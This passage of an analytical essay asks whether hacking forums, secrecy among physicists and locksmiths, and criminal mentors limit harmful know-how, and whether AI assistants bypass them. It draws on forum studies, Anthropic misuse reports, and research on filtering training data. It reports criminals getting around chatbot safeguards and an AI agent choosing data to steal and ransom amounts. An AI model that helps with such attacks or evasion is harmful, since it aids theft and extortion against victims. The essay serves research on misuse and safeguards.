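Ridicule is a very wasteful safeguard. If one beginner in 10,000 means harm and scorn drives off everyone at the same rate, it turns away 9,999 harmless learners for each dangerous one. The ratio may be worse, because someone with a grievance and a goal has more reason to put up with insults than someone trying out a hobby. Stack Overflow's users were trying to keep the site tidy, and the incels were protecting themselves. Any public benefit was accidental, and the communities had no reason to preserve it when their own interests changed.

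Scorn may also harden the people it is supposed to discourage. The little evidence for this comes from a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) compared users who commented there once with those who came back. Returning users' first comments were more likely to have been voted down than one-time visitors' comments. Disapproval may have provoked some people into standing their ground, though heated discussions may also attract both downvotes and repeat visitors.

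The incel who feared expulsion had already made threats and was telling strangers he was afraid of the consequences. A patient listener, human or artificial, might have calmed him down. The forum's members abused him instead, and by their own explanation of why they do this, the best outcome would have been for him to leave.

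## Hacking forums since ChatGPT

Cybercrime is the best test so far of whether AI assistants have replaced a community that teaches something harmful. Beginners have long learned hacking and online fraud on public forums, and researchers have archived these forums for more than 15 years. Most of the work also happens on a computer, where assistants helped novices most in the trials, so if beginners anywhere are leaving human teachers for AI, we should see it here.

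In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a large study of hacking forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) followed talk about AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to July 2026 and concluded that beginners had gained very little skill. Anthropic's reports on criminals who misuse its models are much more alarming, and British officials have become more worried too.

### Choosing what to read

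Hughes and colleagues searched an archive of more than 100 million posts at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding". Vibe coding means telling an AI model in plain language what a program should do and paying little attention to the code it writes. They included the whole thread if it contained even one match, then dropped threads that began before November 2022. This left 97,895 threads, the latest from December 2025.

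Many of these threads had little to do with AI, because the search terms also included "model" and "prompt". The researchers used an open-weight OpenAI model to sort the threads, and it put 97.3 percent under "other".

That still left too much to read, so they combined three samples. They drew 300 threads at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 spread across the topics a separate program had identified. The third sample was the 2,603 threads the OpenAI model had marked as relevant to coding or hacking with AI. Two researchers analysed these 3,203 threads, and one of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

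The model had labelled 106 threads as describing someone who used AI to overcome a barrier. This could have been the most useful number in the study, but when the researchers read the threads, they found that the specific label was wrong almost every time. About a fifth of the threads the model had picked out had nothing to do with AI. The researchers therefore ignored the labels and used the 2,603 threads only as material to read.

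The machine selected mostly long, detailed discussions of AI coding, because the researchers had asked for those. In the random threads, members used AI far more often in other ways. The study's conclusions about beginners therefore depend on what two careful readers noticed, and the study can't show what share of beginners benefited.

### What beginners got from AI

In 2023, sellers on the forums began advertising chatbots without safeguards, supposedly built for crime. Many members asked for free access, and those who got it enjoyed seeing a chatbot discuss forbidden subjects. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used one successfully to learn or to produce working tools. People who said they had developed one of the best-known products admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions. Interest in such products faded from early 2024.

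Ordinary assistants were more useful, mainly to people who could already program. Most success stories came from members' day jobs and hobbies. One member explained that people who don't understand basic code can't tell which part has broken and will struggle even to ask the assistant to fix it. The novices in the biology trials had the same trouble. The researchers found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new security flaw or to make malware meaningfully better.

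Forum members also continued to ridicule each other's work. When one member posted a tutorial on disguising malware with an AI model's help, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, security analysts would only need to work an hour a day. A beginner who asks an assistant in private may still be mocked when he shows others the result.

Another reason for beginners to ignore AI was that they could already get working tools. Forums pass around ready-made scripts, and criminals sell whole services to customers who understand little about how they work. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill now matters only marginally in most cybercrime, although hackers still admire it. The harder work is finding customers, avoiding detection and getting the money out. If a beginner already has a 0.9 chance of obtaining a working tool, even a perfect programming tutor can raise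 his overall chance of success by only about a ninth. This limits what we can learn from the forums about other fields, such as cell culture, where nobody can download a ready-made script to do the work.

AI made more difference to schemes that depend on volume. Members used it to fill spam websites, run social media accounts, write e-books and keep up romance scams, usually with a lot of manual work. The gains were uneven, and some romance scammers complained that potential victims were now talking to chatbots instead.

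*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) found a similar pattern on another forum, Dread, which is on the dark web. It divides the forum's talk about fraud into six stages, and AI came up mostly in the early ones, when people prepare. The stages of carrying out the fraud and extracting the money together contained only eight AI-related events, out of more than 1,000, and the first of the eight appeared 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The study concludes that the evidence only partly supports the common claim that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime.

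Safeguards may explain some of the disappointment. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Open-weight models were slower and less useful. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of AI companies, were surprised to find "compelling evidence" that safeguards made large-scale criminal use harder for beginners. But the complaints may overstate how well safeguards work, because people whose methods still work have good reason to keep them secret.

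### Company as well as answers

Many forum members did not want to learn from a chatbot. One wrote, "I come here for human interaction" (the researchers altered the quotation slightly to protect the member's identity). Others objected to people who built their reputations with chatbot-written posts. When forum owners added their own chatbots to revive interest, many members told them to improve the site instead.

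Hughes and colleagues conclude that newcomers value the friendships and the hacker identity as much as the knowledge. Even the long threads about criminal chatbots were mostly shared entertainment, with people speculating about the future and showing one another what the bots would say. On this view, an assistant that answers every question still doesn't provide much of what brought people to the forum. This may also explain why programmers left Stack Overflow but stayed on Reddit.

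It probably describes the people who stayed. But the researchers could only read posts by people who were still posting, who are the most likely to enjoy the company. Someone who only wanted answers could have left in 2023, or never joined, without posting to explain why. The forums had also been shrinking for years. Members look back on a golden age in the early to mid-2010s, and some blame the more recent loss of traffic on the AI summaries Google shows above its search results.

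### Wider use in 2026

The researchers stopped collecting in December 2025, but later added another seven months because programmers in general had begun to use AI much more around the turn of the year. The extended collection runs to 10 July 2026 and contains 175,290 threads, which implies about 11,000 additional threads a month, up from about 2,600 before. Some of the increase may come from wider collection, or from older threads in which somebody later mentioned AI.

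By then, many forum members had taken up Claude for coding, mostly for the routine programming that any business needs. Newcomers complained that they still couldn't get anything useful out of it without expertise. More members were also struggling to maintain programs that AI had written. Using AI had become normal on other forums but remained controversial on programming forums, where members claimed to recognise AI-written code by its style.

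Some members announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Hughes and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI had become a baseline that no longer gave anyone an advantage. That may be right for the criminal economy, but it is less reassuring about the spread of know-how, because these members still finished their projects, and some of them probably couldn't have done so in 2022.

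The evidence for 2026 is also weaker. Of the 575 threads the researchers read, 548 came from the machine labelling, so at most 27 came only from the other samples. They had already warned that threads chosen by machine give a misleading picture on their own. Mentions of Claude rose quickly across the whole archive in early 2026, so it is fairly certain that coding assistants spread, but much less certain how beginners fared with them.

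### What Anthropic and British officials report

Anthropic can observe some people whom forum researchers can't. In August 2025 it described a criminal who used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs by itself, to automate nearly every part of a series of extortion attacks. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), Claude chose which data to steal and worked out how much ransom to demand. Under the heading "no-code malware", Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also describes someone selling AI-generated ransomware.

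In a later, larger Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, how much the model had contributed and the actual or potential damage. The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

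A user's technical skill was a poor guide to risk. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. ITPro reports that the least skilled users used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. We would expect a much wider gap if beginners were getting nothing from AI.

Guru and colleagues could include only accounts they knew enough about to classify. A beginner who asked two questions and gave up would rarely qualify, so the beginners in the sample were probably unusually persistent. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Better detection may also explain part of the rise.

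These users turned to Claude mainly to prepare for attacks, and fraudsters on the Dread forum also discussed AI mainly for preparation. Sixty-nine percent of the users asked Claude to help develop tools and other resources for an attack, while only 6.5 percent used it to move through a network they had already entered. Over the year, though, Anthropic saw more low- and mid-skill users turning to Claude during live attacks.

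By September the company was making a stronger claim, that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. He took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI agents for nearly all the work in one large theft. Anthropic believes such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

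These cases show that one person can now do a team's work, but few clearly involve beginners. The activist had his own scanning tool, and Anthropic does not say how much he could do before using Claude. A Chinese espionage group in the same report included two undergraduates, but they were studying computer engineering and one had already worked at a security company. The ShinyHunters suspects belonged to an existing criminal network. One of them left passwords and his own server's address exposed, which suggests he was careless or inexperienced, though experts make such mistakes too.

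Google has reached a conclusion similar to Anthropic's. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that criminals and state-backed hackers increasingly use AI to automate and expand their attacks. A "lesser-resourced" attacker can be short of money and staff without being a novice.

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI would help novices most with tricking people and stealing passwords, though they were starting from a low base. This fits later evidence about fraud from the forums. In May 2025 the NCSC thought it highly likely that AI tools would enable more groups, including some outside governments, to break into computer systems.

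The NCSC's assessments from late 2026 mainly cover attackers in general. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it expects AI to make them faster and more efficient without changing what they want. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports a warning that AI-powered malware is likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028. On 1 December, the centre announced a "major step change" in what AI can do. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

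That test measures what the models can do. How much of that ability reaches a beginner depends on who may use the models and for what. The test makes the forum evidence look old, although the most recent of it dates only from July. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

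### Learning a skill or getting a result

Part of the disagreement comes from looking for different things. Hughes and colleagues looked for beginners who had become better at hacking. Anthropic describes people who gave an AI agent a goal and let it work out the rest, often without understanding the systems they had broken into. Someone like that may have learned almost nothing, which fits the finding that novices gained little skill. But he can carry out attacks as long as he has the agent, and they do the same harm whether or not he understands them.

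AI can teach people to hack, but AI agents can also do the hacking themselves. The forum study is better evidence about the first use than the second, which grew quickly in 2026.

The sources also cover different people. Suppose that 10,000 beginners and 500 experienced criminals ask an assistant for help with an attack, and that 0.2 percent of the beginners (20 people) and 10 percent of the criminals (50 people) succeed. A company that investigates the successful attacks would find that 29 percent came from beginners, and could truthfully report that people with little skill were now breaking into networks. The other 9,980 beginners would have failed, and some of them would complain about it on a forum.

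If one in ten of the successful beginners posted about it, there would be two such threads. A random sample of 600 from the archive's 97,895 threads would have about a 1 percent chance of including either one, and reading another 20,000 at random would probably still miss both. The labelling model might have found them, but the researchers report only how many of the threads it selected were relevant, not how many relevant threads it missed.

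Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it published them because they were the most notable and novel it had found. It also has a commercial interest in showing that it catches people who misuse its models. Neither point makes the cases false, but we can't use them to estimate how common such people are.

### People who leave no trace

Most people who use a forum say very little on it. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) examines a leaked database from Nulled, a forum for hacking and stolen accounts, covering January 2015 to May 2016. About 599,000 accounts registered in that time, some presumably duplicates. Roughly 300,000 ever posted, and only 33,127 started a thread.

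A quarter of the opening posts were openly about crime, but over two-thirds of the people who started threads never openly discussed it. Some of them were probably doing nothing illegal, while others may have been hiding their crimes. Hoheisel and colleagues acknowledge that these hidden offenders are hard to count.

This matters because silent readers can switch to an assistant more easily than other forum users. Someone who used to search old threads for an answer can now ask a chatbot instead, without changing the number of posts. Hughes and colleagues also couldn't see closed groups, because they had access only to forums that anyone could join. Nor could they see people who moved to private chats, or newcomers who started with an assistant and never looked for a forum.

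The researchers reply, reasonably, that criminals who find a method that works usually start selling it, along with guides and support. If many people were succeeding with AI out of sight, some of those products should have reached the open forums, but the researchers found hardly any. In earlier periods their absence would have been strong evidence, because a beginner had to get his tools from another criminal.

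But anyone can subscribe to an AI assistant. When members asked for certain automated tools, others generally told them to use the commercial AI products directly, so no market developed. The missing market could mean that AI doesn't help, or that nobody needs a middleman. The researchers interpret a decline in talk about AI-written articles as a sign that the method had become routine. They have some reason to interpret the lack of talk about malware differently, because only the articles topic began with a burst of shared tips and success stories. Still, a lack of discussion is weak evidence of whether AI helps when anyone can buy the product.

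Providers cannot always tell who is using their models, even when the models are not open-weight. Anthropic found that the French-speaking activist had used only stolen access keys for a month, so his activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Forum members also buy and resell accounts.

### Is the community unaffected or bypassed?

A forum can look much the same whether AI has changed little or beginners have started asking AI instead of the forum. The table lists some measurements that would help distinguish these cases.

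| What to measure | If AI has changed little | If beginners are bypassing forums |
|---|---|---|
| First-time posters and basic questions, compared with hobby forums | Follow the earlier trend | Fall faster than before |
| Accounts that read but never post | Follow the earlier trend | Fall, perhaps before posts do |
| Share of newly charged hackers with a known forum alias | Stays about the same | Falls |
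| Lone attackers with no apparent human supplier | Remain a small share of cases | Become a larger share |
| Forum membership among beginners whom providers ban | Common | Rare |

As on Reddit, changes since ChatGPT need to be compared with earlier trends, because cybercrime forums were losing users long before its release. Records of what users read would be especially useful, but researchers usually get them only when someone leaks a forum's database or the police seize its servers.

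A more practical test would be to repeat Campobasso and colleagues' search for the forum aliases of indicted cybercriminals, this time for people who committed their crimes after 2025. If far fewer of them had ever used a forum, that would be good evidence that newcomers were learning elsewhere, though possibly on Telegram rather than from an AI assistant. The test would also take years, because prosecutors often charge people long after the crime.

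Interviews could distinguish between those explanations sooner. Hughes and colleagues recommend talking to forum members and looking beyond the traditional hacking scene. Beginners who have never joined a forum would be the most useful people to interview, but also the hardest to find.

AI might even lead more people to join the forums. A beginner who builds something with an assistant still needs customers, and some of the members with finished projects and no buyers may be such newcomers. Membership could then grow even as people stopped using the forum to learn. To detect this, researchers would need to look beyond the number of posts and find out whether people arrived with questions or with something to sell.

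AI providers could help most quickly. Anthropic already records what the users it bans were trying to do and estimates their skill. It could take a random sample of these accounts, including unremarkable cases. It could then publish how many belonged to beginners, how far those beginners got, and whether they learned from the model or used it to do the work for them.

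## Silence: agreements and habits of not telling

In some fields, the people who know how to do something dangerous say little about it, some because they have agreed to keep quiet and others out of habit. Someone who wants to learn it therefore finds nothing useful to read and nobody to ask. Members of hacking forums, by contrast, are often glad to explain their methods.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) named the risk that communities try to limit by staying silent. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The information can be specific, like a weapon's blueprint, or a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. Repeating something already in print can also add to the danger, because a would-be attacker has many options and public discussion shows him which ones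 experts fear most.

A beginner may have to ask many people before finding one who is willing to teach him. But if one person publishes a secret, everyone looking for it can read it, so silence works only if everyone who knows the secret keeps it.

### Fifty people with a secret

Suppose that 50 people know something dangerous and that each independently has a 0.02 chance of disclosing it. The chance that at least one of them does is

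1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

If each person who knows a secret has a 2 percent chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one of five people will do so is about 10 percent. For a group of 50 to have the same risk, each person's chance of disclosing it would have to fall to about 0.2 percent.

Nobody in the group has to be careless or malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine people who all want what is best for everyone and who each decide alone whether to act. Each person's estimate of the value of publishing is its true value, V, plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero publishes. If V is negative, so that publishing is a mistake, the chance that at least one of N people makes it is

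1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. Bostrom and colleagues call this tendency the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, each person has a 16 percent chance of getting it wrong. With four people, the chance that somebody publishes is about 50 percent. The 0.02 in the first example corresponds to a V of about −2, so a group of 50 well-meaning people would probably release something that 98 percent of such people would correctly judge too harmful.

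Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people can remedy this by sharing their reasoning, demanding stronger grounds for acting as the group gets larger, or voting and accepting the result even if they still disagree. They concede that history doesn't clearly support this advice, since mavericks who defied their peers have done a lot of good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, emphasizes that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons.

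### Physicists and fission

In 1935, when there was still little to hide, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Leading British physicists were cool towards the idea and suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents.

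In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might be possible. Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* telling Joliot that nothing should be published if the neutrons existed. By Weart's account, the letter was more tentative and said that a cable might follow. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French team published evidence of the neutrons.

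Fermi and Szilard had independently found that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. A few days after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold back the Columbia results. Fermi thought that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority, as Bostrom and colleagues would later advise in such cases. Under the group's plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. The group won over a laboratory in Washington, leading physicists in Britain and the editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American journal. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted it would work.

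Only the French still had to agree, and Joliot refused. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also worried that his team would lose the credit and research funding if it kept quiet and others published. As far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, and he doubted that everyone would obey them. Secrecy looked even more pointless after a mistaken American news release suggested that a group in Washington had already announced the same discovery. On 22 April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

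Joliot had selfish reasons as well as honest doubts, so the unilateralist's curse explains only part of his decision. His fear that others would publish first shows a separate weakness of any agreement that everyone must keep. Each member has a reason to break it as soon as he doubts that the others will keep it.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he withheld a paper of his own and persuaded several colleagues to do the same. Fermi "really lost his temper" when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, took Szilard's side. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong and gave up on carbon, which would have suited their reactor. Weart thinks that publishing the correct figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

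That June, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors and asked them to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee released the harmless ones and circulated the others among a limited number of researchers. Breit promised authors that they would eventually get credit, with the original date. Within weeks his plan covered all American fission research, and the government had no part in it. Fear of Germany had changed many minds, and the plan also needed fewer people to cooperate. A handful of editors controlled the journals, so a physicist who disagreed could no longer easily publish alone.

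In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded from their absence that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes, and Soviet intelligence was learning about the Western work anyway.

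### Locksmiths and their customers

Physicists normally publish, but locksmiths have traditionally kept the weaknesses of locks within the trade. In 1851 Alfred Hobbs, who represented an American lock firm at the Great Exhibition in London, picked two famous British locks that many people had considered unpickable. Some people worried that discussing such things openly would teach burglars their business. Hobbs answered in a book two years later that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them", a passage that Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, quotes in *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*

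Hobbs was also selling a rival firm's locks. Picking the British makers' locks seems to have done them little harm, since one of the locks had taken him 51 hours, and the Linda Hall Library says neither firm's sales suffered. His own firm went out of business after another locksmith picked its lock. A century later, the standard textbook on opening safes still advised readers to destroy the book once they had learned the skill.

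In 2002 Blaze discovered a weakness in most master-keyed locks, the kind that let a caretaker open every door in a building with one key. He assumed that he was not the first to find it. After the *New York Times* reported his work in January 2003, locksmiths sent him angry letters, most of which said both that everyone already knew about the weakness and that it was far too dangerous to publish. Both complaints could be true, because "everyone" may have meant locksmiths, and most thieves can be unaware of something that every locksmith knows. Blaze, however, describes the complaints as cancelling each other out in *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003).

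Blaze heard that locksmiths had known about the method for more than half a century and had not warned their customers. But the secret had leaked repeatedly, as one would expect when so many people shared it. If 10,000 locksmiths had known for 50 years, the secret would have had even odds of surviving only if each locksmith's chance of disclosing it was no more than about 1.4 in a million per year. Burglars and curious students had long known similar methods, and people had described them on the internet up to 15 years earlier. Customers still didn't know because they had no reason to go looking.

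Len Sassaman, replying to the news on a mailing list, wrote that most people in physical security thought customers were not the best judges of the threats they faced (*Master Key Copying Revealed*, 2003). That may often be true, but locks that resisted the attack were available, and customers who had never heard of the problem couldn't decide whether the extra protection was worth paying for.

### Silence with an end date

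Software researchers were having the same argument. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw in a Microsoft database program. Microsoft had issued a fix six months earlier, but many users had not installed it. According to *To Tell or Not to Tell* (Fisher, 2003), the worm's creator based it on code that David Litchfield, a British researcher, had published to demonstrate the flaw. Litchfield wondered publicly whether releasing such code did more harm than good. Hundreds of people urged him to continue, and he decided to do so because he thought defenders would otherwise always be behind attackers.

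The usual compromise is to delay publication. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that started looking for flaws in 2014, set a deadline of 90 days. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and a few people can keep a secret much more easily for a short time. If five people know and each has a 2 percent chance of leaking the flaw in a year, the chance of a leak within 90 days is about 2.5 percent.

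Biologists have also tried temporary restraint. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the pause held until the following February, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines. The scientists had stopped the experiments themselves, which are harder to hide than a conversation, and they knew roughly when the pause would end.

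A harder case came in 2011, when two research teams reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In December a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details of the teams' methods. One team had already announced its result at a conference, so the general idea was public. Health officials and flu researchers wanted the details for their own work, but nobody found a practical way to share them with only those people. The board changed its mind in March 2012, and the journals had published both papers in full by the end of June.

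Amateurs have less dangerous know-how to withhold, and nobody can make them withhold it. In 2011, amateur biologists in Europe and North America drafted codes of conduct that commit them to peaceful purposes, but also to openness. Some hobby chemistry forums ban questions about drugs or explosives, but people can still ask them on other sites.

| What people withheld | Who had to cooperate | How long it held | What ended it |
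|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Laboratories in several countries | A few weeks | Joliot's team published |
| American fission results, 1940 | Journal editors and a committee | About five years, later under government control | An official report in 1945 released part of the science |
| The master-key weakness | The whole locksmithing trade | At least 50 years, but only among customers | Blaze's paper and the press |
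| The H5N1 methods | Two teams and two journals | About six months | The advisory board reversed its advice |

### Whom does silence protect?

In *Locks and Full Disclosure*, the security expert Schneier says locksmiths liked keeping customers unaware of weaknesses because they believed it made the locks safer. He told Fisher that under secrecy "nothing improves". Silence protects the maker of a bad lock, who has little reason to fix a weakness that buyers haven't heard of, and it keeps careful buyers from protecting themselves.

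But some dangers have no better lock to buy. Whether publication helps depends largely on how many attackers already know and how many targets can be fixed. Let k be the share of would-be attackers who already know about a weakness, and u the share of targets that would still have it after publication. Before publication, a share k of the attackers can strike any target. Afterwards, if all the attackers learn about it, they can strike only the share u. Publication therefore reduces the number of possible attacks if

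u < k

Suppose 30 percent of burglars know how to defeat a lock, so k is 0.3. If 80 percent of owners replace the lock because of publication, u is 0.2 and publishing helps. If only half of them do, u is 0.5 and publishing makes things worse. Hobbs was in effect claiming that k was close to 1, which would make publishing almost always right. With fission in 1939, few people knew how to make a bomb and no city could defend itself against one, so k was close to 0 and u close to 1.

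The rule also explains why it is appealing to delay publishing the details. If most users install a fix first, u falls before attackers can learn from them. The rule leaves out a long-term benefit, which is that makers build better locks when they expect someone to expose bad ones. It also assumes that someone knows k, and people keeping a secret are likely to underestimate how far it has spread.

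### Leaving material out of an AI model's training

AI models learn largely from text, so they can't copy what nobody wrote down. This protects some trade secrets and much tacit knowledge. Developers can also withhold dangerous material from a model by removing it from the text before training.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with biology. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about biological subjects with both helpful and harmful uses. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded everything it flagged, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

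On one type of test, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats, and they were about as good as the unfiltered model at everything else. Further training usually restores knowledge that a developer has only taught a model to suppress, often within a few hundred steps, but the effect of filtering lasted through up to 10,000 steps of training on relevant scientific text.

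The dataset the researchers used for this further training, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce, although it covered only fairly harmless material. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, because experts would have to be willing to write it.

However, O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions when given the relevant passage. They point out that a person who can find the passage with a search tool doesn't need the model. But the three men in Ohio had plenty of material and couldn't make sense of it, so a model that explains what a beginner has found could still replace part of a teacher. The models were small and the tests covered facts, so the results don't show how well filtering would limit practical help from a leading model.

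Removing whole documents from a model's training data can miss information scattered through harmless ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. They instead removed individual words and parts of words, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest filtered model performed about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. The model's knowledge of related biology suffered much less than its knowledge of medicine.

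Filtering also worked better as the models grew. The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but leading models are far larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering huge datasets can be costly and error-prone, and that it seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Removing a broad field also denies that knowledge to honest users.

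### Working out what people left out

People have often reconstructed missing information, and filtering relies on a model being unable to do this. In 1945 the US government published a report on the atomic bomb that left out much of the sensitive science. Physicists in Pennsylvania started from the report and worked out what they could of the rest, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. By early 1946 they had compiled their notes into a book for publication. In the late 1970s, the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. Bostrom and colleagues note that probably only four governments knew the secret, and each had decided not to tell.

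The 64 percent figure counts only people who already know the answer. It leaves out those who might find it independently, and capable AI models could greatly increase their number. In an early case, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's researchers had used a Claude model to find better attacks on two methods of protecting data, one of them in a deliberately weakened form. Anthropic published the findings and said that no system in use was affected. In the rule above, u was 0, so there was little reason for silence.

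Anthropic was much more guarded on 5 December 2026, when it announced in a joint statement with OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

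Unlike the locksmiths, they have told their customers that there is a problem and what to do about it. They support the government's call to move quickly to newer standards, which use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They say the public faces no immediate threat.

A warning without details can also do harm. Rivals learn from it that there is something to find, which may itself be a useful clue, as Bostrom says of the first atomic bomb. Everyone else has to guess the details. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings had already unsettled markets in the week before the statement.

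Independent discovery may be a greater danger than leaks. Suppose 200 people know the methods and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking them over the next six months. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18 percent. If five other research groups each have a 10 percent chance of making the same discovery in that time, the chance that at least one does is about 41 percent. These numbers are invented, but two companies have already found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledge in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

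The companies also have to stop their own models from helping customers make similar discoveries, and they say they are strengthening safeguards to do this. Once most systems have moved to the newer standards, u will be small, though it may never reach 0, and publishing the methods will be much safer. If the weaknesses affect encryption, anyone who has stored old intercepted messages could still use the methods to read them.

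## Groups that teach, sell and encourage

Physicists and locksmiths kept quiet because they wanted fewer people to know what they knew, but other groups help or encourage people to do harm. Experienced thieves take on apprentices, hackers rent out attacks, and some online groups coax strangers into violence or suicide. The existence of such groups is a serious objection to the idea that communities hold back harmful know-how. If they help as many people as wary groups turn away, an AI assistant that lets people bypass other humans might take away as much harmful help as it adds.

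### Learning from an older offender

The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland argued in the 1930s and 1940s that people learn crime, like most things, from people they are close to. They learn motives and excuses as well as techniques. In his theory, someone turns to crime after encountering more arguments for breaking the law than for obeying it. Sutherland thought films and newspapers mattered little by comparison because they were impersonal. An AI assistant is hard to place in his theory because it is not a friend but, unlike a film or newspaper, it responds to what a person says.

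Criminal mentors are the clearest case of such learning. In *Mentors and Criminal Achievement*, Morselli, Tremblay and McCarthy (2006) interviewed 268 men in five federal prisons in Quebec. Thirty-nine percent said that a mentor had introduced them to crime. The mentors were on average 11.4 years older. Mentored men tended to have more successful criminal careers, with higher illegal earnings and less imprisonment. The link with imprisonment was direct, while the link with earnings ran through some other difference between men with and without mentors.

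The men who had mentors tended to meet them in their late teens or early twenties, when most offenders are drifting away from crime. A mentor may therefore do harm just by keeping a man interested in crime when he would otherwise have stopped. But 61 percent of the men studied had got into crime, and into prison, without a mentor.

Mentors also choose their pupils, and presumably prefer promising ones, who might have done well anyway. Wright (1999) examined a similar problem with data from the Dunedin study, which has followed about a thousand New Zealanders since the early 1970s. Social ties still predicted crime, but less strongly, after accounting for people's self-control earlier in life. Having a mentor probably also predicts success less strongly, but still predicts it, after accounting for how promising the pupil was. Interviewing only prisoners could make mentors seem less helpful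 than they are, since it leaves out anyone whose mentor taught him well enough to avoid prison.

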